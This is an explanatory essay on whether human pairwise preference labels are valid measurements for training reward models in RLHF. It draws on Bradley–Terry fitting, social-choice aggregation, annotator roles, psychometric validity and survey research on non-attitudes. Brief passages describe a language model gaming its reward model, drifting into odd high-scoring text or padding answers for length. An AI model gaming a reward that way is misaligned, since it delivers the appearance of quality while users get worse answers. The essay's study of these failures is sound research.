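# Are human preference labels valid measurements? Testing pairwise judgements before they train a reward model

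## How does a pairwise choice become a reward?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. Developers use it where they cannot define a good answer in advance, as with a tactful reply or an engaging story. Most people can still say which of two attempts they prefer. Developers collect many thousands of these choices, use them to build a scoring system, and adjust the model so that its answers score higher. The method became widely known with the release of ChatGPT in 2022.

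Annotators, mostly paid contractors, choose between two responses to the same prompt, and a pairwise label records which one they chose. A reward model is a second model, trained on these labels, that gives any response a numerical score. This method treats each label as a slightly noisy measurement of a preference the annotator holds. Survey researchers and psychologists have long doubted that people's answers to questions can always be interpreted this way, and the same doubt applies to pairwise labels.

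### From the screen to the label

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians by Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), takes an example from PRISM, a public dataset of people's feedback on many language models. The prompt asks whether the model knows who the South African president is. One response, from the older model Flan-T5-XXL, is just "Jacob Zuma". The other, from GPT-4, names Cyril Ramaphosa and adds that political positions can change, so the user should check a recent source. The participant preferred GPT-4's response.

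Each training example contains the prompt, the chosen response and the rejected response, but not the reason for the choice. The participant may have wanted the right name, liked the caution, or just liked getting a full sentence.

Annotators often supply more than this. In *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), a dataset of about 40,000 comparisons from the chip company NVIDIA, annotators chose from a six-step scale running from "Response 1 is much better" to "Response 2 is much better", with a further option for "Neither response is valid". They also wrote a sentence or two of justification, and could search the internet but not consult a language model. Developers often discard these gradations. Lambert notes in *Preference Data* that developers using an early eight-point scale still reduced the answers to a binary signal before training the reward model. He also points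 out that the chosen answer is often only the better of the two, and both may be wrong.

### Fitting scores to choices

The usual bridge from choices to scores is the Bradley–Terry model, published in 1952. It assumes that every response has a hidden score, and that the chance of an annotator choosing A over B depends only on how far A's score lies above B's:

$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,A)}}{e^{r(x,A)} + e^{r(x,B)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

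Here $x$ is the prompt, $A$ and $B$ are the two responses, and $P(A \succ B \mid x)$ is the probability that an annotator prefers $A$ to $B$ for that prompt. The hidden scores of the two responses are $r(x,A)$ and $r(x,B)$. The constant $e$ is about 2.718. The logistic function $\sigma$ turns any number $z$ into a probability. If the two scores are equal, the probability is $\sigma(0) = 0.5$, so the annotator is equally likely to prefer either response.

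The prediction depends only on the difference between the scores. Scores of 14 and 13 give the same prediction as scores of 4 and 3, so no number of comparisons can show whether two responses are both excellent or both dreadful. The zero point is a convention, so developers can choose where to put it. OpenAI shifted the scores for InstructGPT, the 2022 model whose recipe later work followed, until answers written by its annotators averaged zero.

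To build the reward model, developers usually take a pretrained language model and replace its last layer with one that puts out a single number. They then adjust its parameters to make this loss as small as possible:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln \sigma\big(r_\theta(x_i, y_i^{+}) - r_\theta(x_i, y_i^{-})\big)$$

Here $\theta$ is the set of the reward model's adjustable parameters, $r_\theta$ is the score the model gives with those parameters, $N$ is the number of labels, and $\ln$ is the natural logarithm. For label $i$, $x_i$ is the prompt, $y_i^{+}$ is the response the annotator chose, and $y_i^{-}$ is the one the annotator rejected. A label adds little to the loss if the chosen response already scores well above the rejected one, and a lot if the rejected one scores higher. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes this as logistic regression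 on score differences.

Suppose four annotators compare the same two responses, and three choose A. Write $d$ for the score gap, $r(x,A) - r(x,B)$. The four labels together contribute

$$-3\ln\sigma(d) - \ln\sigma(-d)$$

to the sum. With no gap at all ($d = 0$) this comes to 2.77. With a gap of 3 it comes to 3.19, because the one annotator who chose B now counts as a very surprising event. The minimum lies between. Setting the derivative, $4\sigma(d) - 3$, to zero gives $\sigma(d) = 3/4$, which means $e^d = 3$ and $d = \ln 3$, about 1.1. There the total is 2.25. The fitted gap is just the observed odds, three to one, on a logarithmic scale.

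Quite different situations produce that gap of 1.1. All four annotators might lean mildly towards A, each choosing it three times in four. Three might firmly prefer A and the fourth B. Or two might prefer A while the other two have no view and choose at random, which on average also gives three votes for A.

### Aggregation without a vote

Four labels on one pair is unusual. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's paper on InstructGPT, reports that most comparisons went to only one contractor each because of cost. PRISM assigns one participant to each conversation, so no two people ever judge the same item, as Jha (2026) found in *Whose Gold?* when trying to compare groups of annotators. In one of the source datasets for *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025), most comparisons also have a single labeller.

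A large set of labels can contain less independent evidence than it appears to. OpenAI's contractors ranked between four and nine responses at a time, and the researchers split each ranking into all its possible pairs, so a ranking of nine yields 36 comparisons. Those comparisons all reflect one person's view of one prompt. The researchers found them so correlated that the reward model overfit when they were shuffled into the data as separate items.

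When each pair has only one label, the loss on that label alone has no minimum, because it keeps falling as the reward gap between the two responses widens. The other pairs limit the gap, since the same parameters must fit them too. Suppose four annotators each label one pair, each for a different prompt, and the only difference the reward model can detect within each pair is that one response is shorter. If three choose the shorter response and one chooses the longer, the best-fitting bonus for being shorter is again $\ln 3$. The fitting combines their choices as if they had voted on brevity, even though no two of them judged the same text.

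Aggregation means any way of combining many labels into one verdict or score, and in RLHF much of it happens in fitting the reward model. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) show in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that this fitting amounts to the Borda voting rule in the ideal case, with unlimited comparisons and a reward model that can give each response any score. It ranks responses by their Borda score, the average rate at which a response beats a randomly drawn rival. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) contains an earlier proof for RLHF that covers any influence on the choice missing from the data, such as who the annotator was.

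The rule for combining annotators' choices can change which response scores highest. If six of ten annotators rank three responses A, B, C and the other four rank them B, C, A, then A beats a random rival 60% of the time. B does so 70% of the time, because everyone prefers it to C. The Bradley–Terry fit therefore gives B the top score, although six of the ten prefer A to B. If the developers had first taken a majority vote on each pair, A would have beaten both rivals and come first. Halpern and colleagues note that many prominent projects do take that vote before fitting. This discards the margin, so a six-to-four split counts the same as a ten-to-nothing split.

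The HelpSteer3 team used a different aggregation method. Three to five people judged each pair. The researchers averaged the three answers closest to one another, or dropped the pair if those three were more than two steps apart. They took wide disagreement to mean that the task was too subjective or that somebody had missed something. This is a reasonable way to clean the data, but it meant the team decided which disagreements counted as error before any reward model existed.

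### From scores to a language model

In the last step the reward model stands in for the annotators. The language model writes responses to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm shifts the language model towards responses with high scores. Left unchecked, this drifts into strange text that happens to score well, so developers add a penalty for moving too far from the starting point:

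$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot\mid x)}\, r_\theta(x,y) \;-\; \tau\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

Here $\pi$ is the language model under training, treated as a probability distribution over responses $y$ to a prompt $x$, and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the model before this step. $\mathbb{E}$ denotes an average over prompts and the responses the model produces. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far $\pi$ has moved from $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, and $\tau$ sets the strength of the penalty for moving.

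If training reaches the exact optimum, a score gap of $d$ between two responses multiplies the odds of the model producing the higher-scoring one by $e^{d/\tau}$. With the gap of $\ln 3$, the odds triple when $\tau = 1$ and grow by a factor of $3^{10}$, or 59,049, when $\tau = 0.1$. Real training stops short of the optimum, but the calculation supports Halpern and colleagues' warning that seemingly minor aggregation errors in the reward model can become large in the language model. Some developers skip the separate reward model and train the language model directly on the labels, most often with direct preference optimisation, which keeps the Bradley–Terry assumption.

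Preference training is one of three kinds of training that follow pretraining, according to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026). The other two are imitation of example answers and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which come from an automatic check, such as comparing a mathematical answer with a known solution. Developers now use verifiable rewards for much of the training in mathematics and programming. For open-ended tasks, they increasingly use rubrics, which are lists of explicit criteria that a second language model applies to each response. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes rubrics as extending reinforcement learning to tasks where correctness is not binary.

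AI models also supply pairwise labels. Lambert estimates that a human label costs a dollar or more, sometimes above ten dollars per prompt, and an AI label less than a cent. Companies still buy human data, and many regard it as a competitive advantage. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human labels have high noise and low bias, and AI labels the reverse. This favours human labels, because noise averages out over enough labels and bias does not, but it is disputed whether human labels have low bias.

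### What the procedure takes for granted

A bathroom scale helps distinguish the terms of that dispute. The construct is what the scale's owner wants to know, body weight, and the instrument is the scale itself. For pairwise labels, the construct is something like helpfulness, or the annotator's preference. The instrument is everything that elicits the choice: the question, the instructions, the answer options, the screen layout and the order of the responses.

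If the scale always reads two kilos too high, someone who weighs 70 kilos and steps on it five times will get 72 each time, and the average will also be 72. The scale is perfectly reliable because repeated measurements agree, but its validity is poor because the number is not the person's weight.

A constant error of that kind would not harm a reward model, because Bradley–Terry fitting uses only the differences between scores, and an error added equally to both scores cancels out. The dangerous errors affect only some responses, like a scale that adds two kilos only for people wearing boots. If annotators pick the longer response because it looks thorough at a glance, longer responses get a bonus in every comparison, and collecting more labels only makes the estimate of that bonus more precise.

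High agreement between annotators is therefore useful but limited evidence that their labels are valid. Wang and colleagues report a weighted kappa, a measure of agreement corrected for chance, of 0.89 out of 1 for HelpSteer3. They credit careful recruitment, quality control, and the removal of outlying answers and of pairs with large disagreements, so part of the figure reflects the cleaning. InstructGPT's contractors agreed with each other about 73% of the time. We can't tell from either number whether the annotators were agreeing about helpfulness or about how thorough a response looked.

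Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, spell out what has to be true for the labels to mean what developers take them to mean. They find three assumptions in the standard procedure:

- each person has a preference about the response in question;
- the annotation task captures that preference;
- when annotators disagree, aggregation recovers the true signal.

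Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023) had already noticed parts of this in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*. Their own list begins with the premises that human preferences exist and that all of them can be quantified and measured, and they observed that some economists reject even the first. Most recent criticism has focused on the aggregation assumption, on the grounds that disagreement may reflect real differences in values that no single score should average away. Ghafouri and colleagues think the other two assumptions deserve attention first. If an annotator had no preference, or chose because of how the screen presented the options, the choice doesn't reflect a difference in values that a better voting rule could preserve.

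In their account, the procedure works reasonably well under three conditions. The construct must be well defined, so that annotators share an understanding of what they are judging. Annotators must already hold attitudes that are stable across time and context. Elicitation must also be valid, meaning that the interface captures the construct without systematic distortion. When these conditions hold, disagreement is mostly random error, and combining labels removes it.

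The question about the South African president comes close to meeting all three conditions. One response has the wrong name, and most annotators would count that against it and would probably do so again next week. A request for advice about a family quarrel is less likely to meet them. One annotator may take "helpful" to mean informative, another may take it to mean comforting, and a third may not have considered what it means until seeing the two responses. Ghafouri and colleagues grant that many RLHF tasks, especially those with a clear difference in quality, plausibly satisfy the conditions. They worry about judgements of harm, political neutrality, emotional support and the like.

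They also concede that if one person would choose A in 75% of contexts, that is a weak preference with a definite size, and training on it, as the standard model does, is defensible. But they object that the same 75% can come from people with no preference at all, or from choices that follow the wording or the order of presentation. Telling these apart takes more than a single label. It takes information such as the same person's answer to the same pair on another day, and in most widely used datasets the same person rarely rates the same output twice.

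## What is a preference label meant to measure, and do annotators read the question alike?

An annotator who consistently makes the same choice may still be answering a different question from the one the developer intended. In *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025) imagine a user who feels tired and has trouble concentrating. One reply tells the user to see a doctor at once and mentions depression, diabetes and a brain tumour. Another promises that the user is healthy and recommends sleep.

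An annotator comparing these replies could be judging at least four things. The simplest is which reply they would rather receive themselves. They might instead judge which reply would better help this user, who may or may not be ill. They might be applying a developer's policy, such as never telling people they are healthy without an examination. Or they might be considering what people in general would accept from a machine that brings up brain tumours.

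The label could measure any of these four constructs, and they can conflict. A nervous annotator might like the soothing reply best but think the alarming one would do the user more good. Outcome data would be needed to show whether the responses people like best actually help them. For the question about the South African president, all four constructs lead to the same choice. In the medical case they don't, and the label records which reply the annotator chose but not which construct they judged it by.

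### Three jobs for an annotator

What a preference label should measure depends on why developers ask annotators for their judgement. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles. In the extension role, annotators stand in for developers who have no time to judge every case. They should choose what the developers would have chosen, and the developers can overrule them freely. In the evidence role, annotators know something the developers don't. They may know a fact, such as whether a dose of medicine is safe, or a community's opinion, such as whether a joke would cause offence. In the authority role, the annotators decide. Because of who they are, their choice gives the developers a reason to change the model, even if the developers think the choice is wrong.

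The roles call for different people, different questions and different checks:

| Role | Who should annotate | A question that fits | Does agreement between annotators support the labels? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | People who judge as the developers do | Which response best fits company policy? | Yes, and so does agreement with the developers' own labels |
| Evidence about facts | People with the relevant knowledge | Given what you know, is this response true? | Yes |
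| Evidence about a community | A representative sample, or people who know the community well | Would most people find this offensive? | No |
| Authority | A random or representative group | Should the system be able to produce this? | No |

Agreement doesn't help in the last two rows because a population may really be divided. If a company wants to know how a divided public feels and its annotators nearly all agree, it has probably recruited too narrow a group.

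OpenAI's work on InstructGPT is a clear case of extension. The researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences. They answered contractors' questions about edge cases in a chat room, and when hiring they used 75% agreement with their own judgements as a soft cut-off. The contractors' agreement with each other was therefore partly a result of this selection. That is fine if the aim is to reproduce the researchers' judgement, but it makes the agreement weak evidence that people at large would agree.

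In 2022, Anthropic's researchers let crowdworkers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit, and didn't filter the workers by agreement. Coyne classes this as evidence, because the researchers said they were hoping for the "wisdom of the crowd". That is debatable, because if every worker may define harm, there is no single fact for the crowd to judge, and the exercise looks at least as much like a vote.

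In each of these roles, one contractor's taste matters only as a sample of a population's taste or as one vote among many. Coyne finds it implausible that a lone annotator has any authority over a developer. A group might acquire some authority if it is random or representative and the developer consents to follow its choices. Annotation is expensive and depends heavily on crowdworkers, so few datasets are representative enough to qualify.

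Annotators often can't tell which role they are in. OpenAI told its contractors to make sure outputs were helpful, truthful and harmless. A contractor could read that as an instruction to apply company policy, personal conscience or community standards. Coyne calls the result fragmentation and suggests it partly explains why annotators so often disagree. The conjecture is plausible, but Coyne has no experiment to support it and calls for studies of how instructions change what annotators do.

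Coyne's proposed remedy is to split annotation into separate qualities and give each its own role. Developers would set the model's tone, since it is their product. People with the right knowledge would judge medication doses, and a sample of the community would judge offensiveness. A representative body would have authority over whether a model should say who won the 2020 US presidential election or decline to answer. This last proposal is the hardest to accept, because the body might vote to withhold a correct answer. Coyne grants that there is one, but thinks that refusing to state it raises questions of democratic legitimacy.

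### Two accounts of validity

Once a developer has chosen a construct, somebody has to show that the labels measure it. Psychologists have argued since the 1950s about how to show that a test measures what it is meant to measure.

Psychologists can sometimes check a test against a trusted criterion. For example, they can compare pupils' scores on a multiple-choice spelling test with the same pupils' results on a dictation test. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, considered qualities like anxiety, which have no such criterion. They held that such a quality, or construct, gets its meaning from a network of laws connecting it to other constructs and, at some point, to things people can observe. Psychologists validate a test of the construct by checking predictions derived from the network.

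In their invented example, scores on a test correlate at 0.50 with how much a student's palms sweat on hearing of a failed exam. The test could be measuring anxiety or academic ambition. Anxiety becomes the more likely explanation because the scores also correlate at 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness and at 0.68 with an existing anxiety scale. Ambition is unlikely because the scores have almost no correlation with social class or career aims. No single result proves that the test measures anxiety, but repeated failed predictions would refute that interpretation.

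The same approach would work for pairwise labels. If they measure how useful a response is, the preferred responses should solve more users' problems, and specialists in the subject should tend to prefer them too. The choices should be unrelated to anything irrelevant to usefulness, such as which side of the screen a response was on. Cronbach and Meehl also recommended watching people take the test. If students get a mathematics problem wrong because they misread the question, their low scores don't show that they are bad at mathematics.

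Samuel Messick, a psychologist at the Educational Testing Service, developed this into a general theory. His *Validity of Psychological Assessment* defines validity as an overall judgement of how well evidence and theory support the ways people interpret scores and act on them. On this view, validity belongs to the meaning of the scores rather than to the test. Messick also includes the social consequences of using the scores in this judgement.

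Whether preference labels are valid depends on what they are used to measure. InstructGPT's labels may be good evidence of what OpenAI's researchers wanted in 2022 but poor evidence of what users in another country want today. A company that reuses a public dataset for a new purpose, even with the labels unchanged, needs a new argument that they are valid for that purpose.

Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004), in *The Concept of Validity*, think other accounts make validity too complicated. They hold that a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the results. For a pairwise label, this means there must be something to measure, such as the annotator's preference or a difference in usefulness between the responses, and differences in it must affect which response the annotator is likely to choose. The validity of a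 preference label can therefore depend on whether annotators have a preference before anyone asks for one, which is an empirical question.

Suppose that more capable language models write answers that are both longer and more useful, and that annotators pick whichever answer is longer. Their labels would correlate with usefulness and with most other things that a measure of usefulness should correlate with. They would still be invalid as measures of usefulness under the causal requirement of Borsboom and colleagues, because usefulness plays no part in the choice. Someone following Cronbach and Meehl could also find the problem, but only if they thought to test pairs in which the shorter answer is more useful.

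Causes matter here because developers use preference labels to change the kind of answers that annotators judged. A model rewarded for length, for example, can learn to write long answers that are no use to anyone. By contrast, a correlation is often enough for a psychologist who gives the same test to similar people next year.

Neither theory fits the authority role neatly. A ballot doesn't measure which candidate deserves to win, so it makes little sense to ask whether the candidate's merit caused the vote. Messick's concern with whether an action is appropriate still applies. The instrument can also be faulty, since a voter who misreads the ballot may mark the wrong name.

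In *Helpful, Harmless, Honest?*, D'Alonzo, Kreuter and Booth (2026) judged RLHF by the standards of survey research, a field that routinely deals with such problems. They found that current practice falls short on construct validity and in how developers define the population they are sampling, aggregate the answers and interpret them. Developers tell raters in advance what counts as good behaviour, then filter out or collapse the disagreements that remain. They also read OpenAI's public technical reports, system cards and product documents from 2017 onwards, and concluded that companies disclose too little about RLHF for outsiders to judge how well deployed systems reflect a range of views.

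Companies disclose little about their labels, so some may have checked them without publishing the results. Telling people how to interpret the question is a fault in an opinion poll, but it is ordinary training in a job where staff apply company rules. D'Alonzo and colleagues allow for this by treating RLHF as a hybrid of survey research and content moderation. It becomes a problem when a company trains its annotators like moderators and then presents their labels as the public's opinion. Coyne calls this misattribution and warns that it lets developers appear to hand over responsibility that they have kept.

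### One word, several questions

Suppose three annotators compare replies to someone who has just lost a job. One takes "helpful" to mean informative and picks the reply that explains unemployment benefit. Another takes it to mean supportive and picks the reply that acknowledges the shock. The third takes it to mean actionable and picks the reply that lists calls to make. Ghafouri and colleagues, who distinguish these three readings, point out that repeating the question won't reveal the problem, because each annotator can give the same answer every time by sticking to their own reading.

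Cronbach and Meehl saw the same difficulty with "aggressiveness". If one psychologist uses the word only for open assault and another includes repressed hostility, evidence that convinces one of them that a test measures aggressiveness will convince the other that it doesn't. They concluded that whoever proposes a measure must spell out the construct clearly enough for others to accept or reject it.

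Psychometricians say an instrument has measurement invariance when it measures the same construct in the same way for different groups of people. They check for this by looking for differential item functioning, in which people who are equal on the construct respond differently to an item depending on their group. The standard example is a school arithmetic problem about baseball. Among pupils who are equally good at arithmetic, those who have never seen a baseball game do worse, so for them the problem partly tests knowledge of baseball.

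The comparison has to be between people who are equal on the construct, because a raw difference in scores between groups doesn't show that the instrument is flawed. It can even be evidence that the instrument works. Cronbach and Meehl cite a scale of attitudes towards the church whose makers supported it by showing that churchgoers and non-churchgoers scored differently. Equal scores would have been a good reason to doubt the scale.

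To apply this to pairwise labels, take a set of pairs and in each one call the more comforting response $A$. Two groups of annotators choose the more helpful response. A logistic model of their choices, with terms for the group, is

$$P(\text{annotator } j \text{ chooses } A \text{ in pair } i) = \sigma\big(\alpha + \beta u_i + \gamma g_j + \delta\, g_j u_i\big)$$

Here $u_i$ is how much more useful $A$ is than $B$ by the developer's definition, measured without using these labels. It is negative when $B$ is more useful. The group term $g_j$ is 0 for annotators in group 1 and 1 for group 2. The coefficient $\beta$ is how strongly usefulness affects group 1's choices, and $\alpha$ is any tendency, shared by both groups, to choose the comforting response. Group 2's extra tendency to choose that response is $\gamma$, and $\delta$ is how much more or less strongly usefulness affects group 2's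 choices than group 1's. If the instrument works the same way for both groups, $\gamma$ and $\delta$ are both zero.

Now suppose that $\alpha = 0$, $\beta = 1$, $\gamma = 1$ and $\delta = 0$. The groups then choose the comforting response at these rates:

| Usefulness advantage of $A$ | Group 1 | Group 2 | Both groups, mixed equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 27% | 50% | 38% |
| 0 | 50% | 73% | 62% |
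| +1 | 73% | 88% | 81% |

In the middle row, the two responses are equally useful, but group 2 chooses the comforting one 73% of the time. If a hundred different people from each group each judged one such pair and split in these proportions, the estimate of $\gamma$ would be $\ln(73/27)$, about 1.0. Its 95% confidence interval would run from roughly 0.4 to 1.6, so chance would be an unlikely explanation. In the top row, group 2 splits evenly between a comforting response and one that is one unit more useful, so these annotators value comfort as much as one unit of usefulness.

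A reward model trained without data on group membership fits the last column. It learns a comfort bonus of about half a unit, which is too high for group 1 and too low for group 2.

This method requires a value for $u$, which has no obvious source. In an exam, psychometricians usually match pupils on their total score over the other questions. Pairwise labels have no such total, so a developer would need an independent measure of usefulness, or some pairs that everyone is known to read alike. The test also misses any misreading that the groups share. If everyone takes "helpful" to mean comforting, $\alpha$ absorbs the effect and $\gamma$ is zero. Finally, the test finds differences only between the groups the analyst chooses to compare. Splitting annotators by age or nationality won't reveal two readings that are equally common in every age group and country.

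### When is a group difference a fault?

Suppose the developer has good data and $\gamma$ really is 1. If the guidelines define a helpful response as one that leaves the user able to act, group 2 is giving credit for something outside the definition, which is a measurement fault. The developer should rewrite the instructions, retrain the annotators or adjust for that credit.

But if the aim is to learn what each annotator would like to receive, there may be nothing wrong with the labels. Group 2 likes comfort more, and $\gamma$ measures how much more. Adjusting for it would erase the preference the developer wanted to record. The choices and the estimate of $\gamma$ are the same in both cases.

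A larger sample cannot settle this, because the test compares people who are equal on the construct the label is meant to measure, and the developer has to choose that construct first. In the example, the analyst holds constant how useful the responses are by the developer's definition, which makes sense if the construct is usefulness. If the construct is personal preference, holding usefulness constant does not make two annotators who value comfort differently equal on it.

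Coyne's roles help with that decision. In the extension role, a group difference means that at least one group is failing to reproduce the developers' judgement, while in the authority role it is part of the result. A difference is harder to interpret when labels serve as evidence about facts, because one group may know something the other doesn't. Coyne mentions the view, from standpoint epistemology, that often only people in a particular social position can anticipate how a decision will harm them. If so, a group that marks more responses as harmful may be more accurate, and adjusting its labels to match everyone else's would discard the best information in the dataset.

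Ghafouri and colleagues suggest that personalised models may be appropriate when annotators have different values, and that developers should improve the question when annotators read it differently. If a developer personalises in response to a misreading, the model is tuned to how each user understands an English word. Trying to "correct" a real difference in values imposes one group's values on the other.

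One way to separate the cases is to ask the question without the disputed word. Suppose two annotators agree that one reply is more comforting and the other more practical, but disagree about which is more helpful. The developer can ask them which reply the model should have sent. If they now agree, they were probably disagreeing about the word "helpful". If they still disagree, they may well value different things.

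This won't always give a clear answer. Someone may take "helpful" to mean comforting because they believe a person in distress needs comfort most. Ghafouri and colleagues themselves observe that "helpfulness" contains trade-offs that annotators weigh according to their values. That annotator reads the word differently because their values differ, so the choice between improving the question and personalising the model is less clear than Ghafouri and colleagues suggest. The developer can still define the word and ask annotators to set their own view aside, or ask for that view openly. Both are reasonable, but the labels will measure different things.

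### What are annotators disagreeing about?

Researchers commonly sort disagreements into noise and signal. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) counts lapses of attention, mistakes and unclear guidelines as noise, which researchers can usually reduce by improving the task. It counts disagreement as signal when the task requires annotators to draw on their own beliefs and experience.

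It can be hard to tell from the labels whether annotators have different values or read the question differently. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of research on annotator disagreement, traces it to the data, the task and the annotators, and notes that these causes interact. Ambiguous language, for instance, can lead people with different identities to interpret the same text in systematically different ways. So a systematic difference between groups doesn't prove that they have different values, because an unclear question can also produce one.

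*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) provides the most detailed evidence on preference data, using two datasets that kept every annotator's answer. In MultiPref, four annotators gave their preference for each of about 10,000 pairs of responses. In HelpSteer2, three to five annotators scored each response's helpfulness from 1 to 5, and the researchers inferred preferences from the differences between scores. The researchers set aside pairs for which everyone reported a tie or only a slight preference. Annotators still disagreed about which response was better in 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs.

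The researchers then read samples of the disputed pairs and sorted the likely causes into ten categories. A pair could have several causes:

| Likely cause of the disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| A prompt open to several readings | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
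| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |

In MultiPref, another 20% of the disagreements involved two responses that refused the request in different ways. The researchers concluded that most disagreements come from annotators' individual preferences and relatively few from annotator error.

The evidence against simple error is stronger than the evidence for predilections. Zhang and colleagues inferred the causes from the text and didn't ask the annotators to explain their choices. When three of the researchers independently classified 50 new pairs from each dataset, their agreement was moderate, with a kappa just under 0.6.

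The examples also allow more than one explanation. One user had overheard the term "Schrödinger's cat" and wanted it explained, and one response was more technical than the other. An annotator who chose the plainer one may like plain prose, or may have pictured a beginner and judged what would help that person. These are different constructs, but both would appear in the table as a disagreement about complexity.

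Another prompt told the model to pretend to be a PostgreSQL server (database software). One response described itself in the first person as robust and scalable, while the other displayed a command prompt. Annotators may have agreed about what "better" means but disagreed about what the user wanted. A clearer prompt would settle that disagreement, but redefining "helpful" wouldn't.

Annotators agreed somewhat more in the dataset that asked about helpfulness (weighted kappa 0.39) than in the one that asked about preference (0.27). The datasets also differed in their prompts, annotators and response formats, so we can't attribute the higher agreement to the more specific question.

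Written principles can help define what a preference label should measure, but they can still leave room for judgement. Buyl and colleagues examined how much room they leave in two public safety datasets, the harmlessness part of Anthropic's HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF from Peking University. They took 21 principles from an earlier public consultation, such as rejecting cruelty and being helpful. For every pair of responses, they had GPT-4o judge which one better followed each principle, or whether neither did. In 15–20% of pairs, at least two principles favoured different responses. In the rest, either all the principles that favoured a response favoured the same one, or no principle favoured either.

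When the principles agreed on which response was better, human annotators still chose the other one 28.9% of the time in HH-RLHF and 14.4% of the time in PKU-SafeRLHF. Buyl and colleagues call this arbitrariness and compare the process to a kangaroo court.

That is too harsh for what they measured. Neither dataset came with a complete list of principles, so the researchers chose their own, and the annotators were departing from rules that nobody had given them. The researchers also acknowledge that the supposed consensus is partly GPT-4o's own reading of the principles. When they had GPT-4o choose between the responses directly, it went against the consensus less than 1% of the time. On the HH-RLHF pairs, Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so 9.3% of the time and DeepSeek-V3 15.6%. Some of the human departures must therefore reflect reasonable differences over how to apply a principle, and others may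 come from annotators answering a different question.

PKU-SafeRLHF allows a more direct look at that possibility, because its annotators recorded which response was better overall, which was more helpful and which was safer. Buyl and colleagues inferred from each set of labels which principles the annotators put first when principles conflicted. The overall labels ordered about 26% of the pairs of principles differently from the helpfulness labels, and about 32% differently from the safety labels. "Better" doesn't appear to have meant the same as either "more helpful" or "safer", and with standard errors of around four points on each figure, it isn't clear which it was closer to.

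Annotators still disagree a good deal when given careful instructions. For *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*, Lv, Zhou and colleagues (2026) recruited 16 people with at least a master's degree to compare long research reports written by AI systems. The guidelines defined four criteria and said which should take priority if they conflicted. Before starting, each annotator had to match the researchers' verdicts on at least 80% of 20 practice pairs. By Coyne's standards, the resulting labels are largely extension, although the researchers call them human preferences.

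At least three annotators judged each of 5,651 pairs. Any two of them agreed 71.4% of the time, for a kappa of 0.43. The figure varied with the topic:

| Topic | Agreement (Fleiss' kappa) |
|---|---|
| Law and regulation | 0.50 |
| Science and technology | 0.48 |
| Daily life | 0.37 |
| Arts | 0.35 |

Lv and colleagues attribute the pattern to some topics being easier to verify and others being inherently subjective, which is probably part of the explanation. They also kept only the two best reports for each question, which made the comparisons close and lowered agreement, perhaps more on some topics than on others. A criterion like completeness is also easier to apply to a report on a tax rule than to one on a painter. Annotators judging the report on the painter may have different tastes or different ideas of what a complete report would contain, and a kappa of 0.35 could result from either.

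## Do people hold a preference before they are asked for one?

Some of the annotators who disagree about a report on a painter may have had no view until they were asked for one. Political scientists encountered this possibility in opinion polls in the 1960s and still disagree about how often it happens. Psychologists and economists have had a similar argument about choices between gambles.

### Answers that looked random

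The argument about polls began with Philip Converse's *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964). He used a panel survey, in which interviewers asked the same American voters the same questions three times over four years. The questions covered issues such as school desegregation, foreign aid, and whether government or private business should provide housing and electric power. On a typical issue, about 13 people in 20 took the same side in successive interviews, compared with the 10 in 20 expected if everyone had answered by tossing a coin.

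Converse could predict people's answers in the third interview just as well from the first interview, four years earlier, as from the second, two years earlier. If people had simply changed their minds, answers four years apart should have matched less well than answers two years apart.

He proposed that part of the public holds a perfectly stable opinion and everyone else answers at random. If $s$ is the share with a stable opinion, the share who take the same side twice is

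$$s + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-s)$$

Thirteen in 20 is 0.65, which gives $s = 0.3$. On the question about housing and power, this model fitted the data almost perfectly, and Converse estimated that under 20% of the electorate had real opinions. The model fitted the other issues less well, which Converse attributed to a small group who really had changed their minds. An answer from someone who has no opinion became known as a non-attitude.

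Some people who answer at random will look consistent. If they pick between two answers with equal probability, a quarter of them will give the same answer three times in a row. With $s = 0.3$, 30% of the public have real opinions and another 17.5% look consistent by chance. More than a third of the people who seem to hold a steady view would be guessing.

However, the same figures can arise without any guessers. Suppose each person leans one way and answers in line with that lean 77% of the time. Two answers from the same person then match with probability $0.77^2 + 0.23^2$, or about 0.65. The share who answer the same way three times is 47.5% under both accounts. Even with a fourth interview, the share who answer the same way every time would differ only slightly, at 39% with guessers and 36% without. Converse's result is good evidence that people were not gradually changing their minds,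 but it does little to rule out real but weak leanings.

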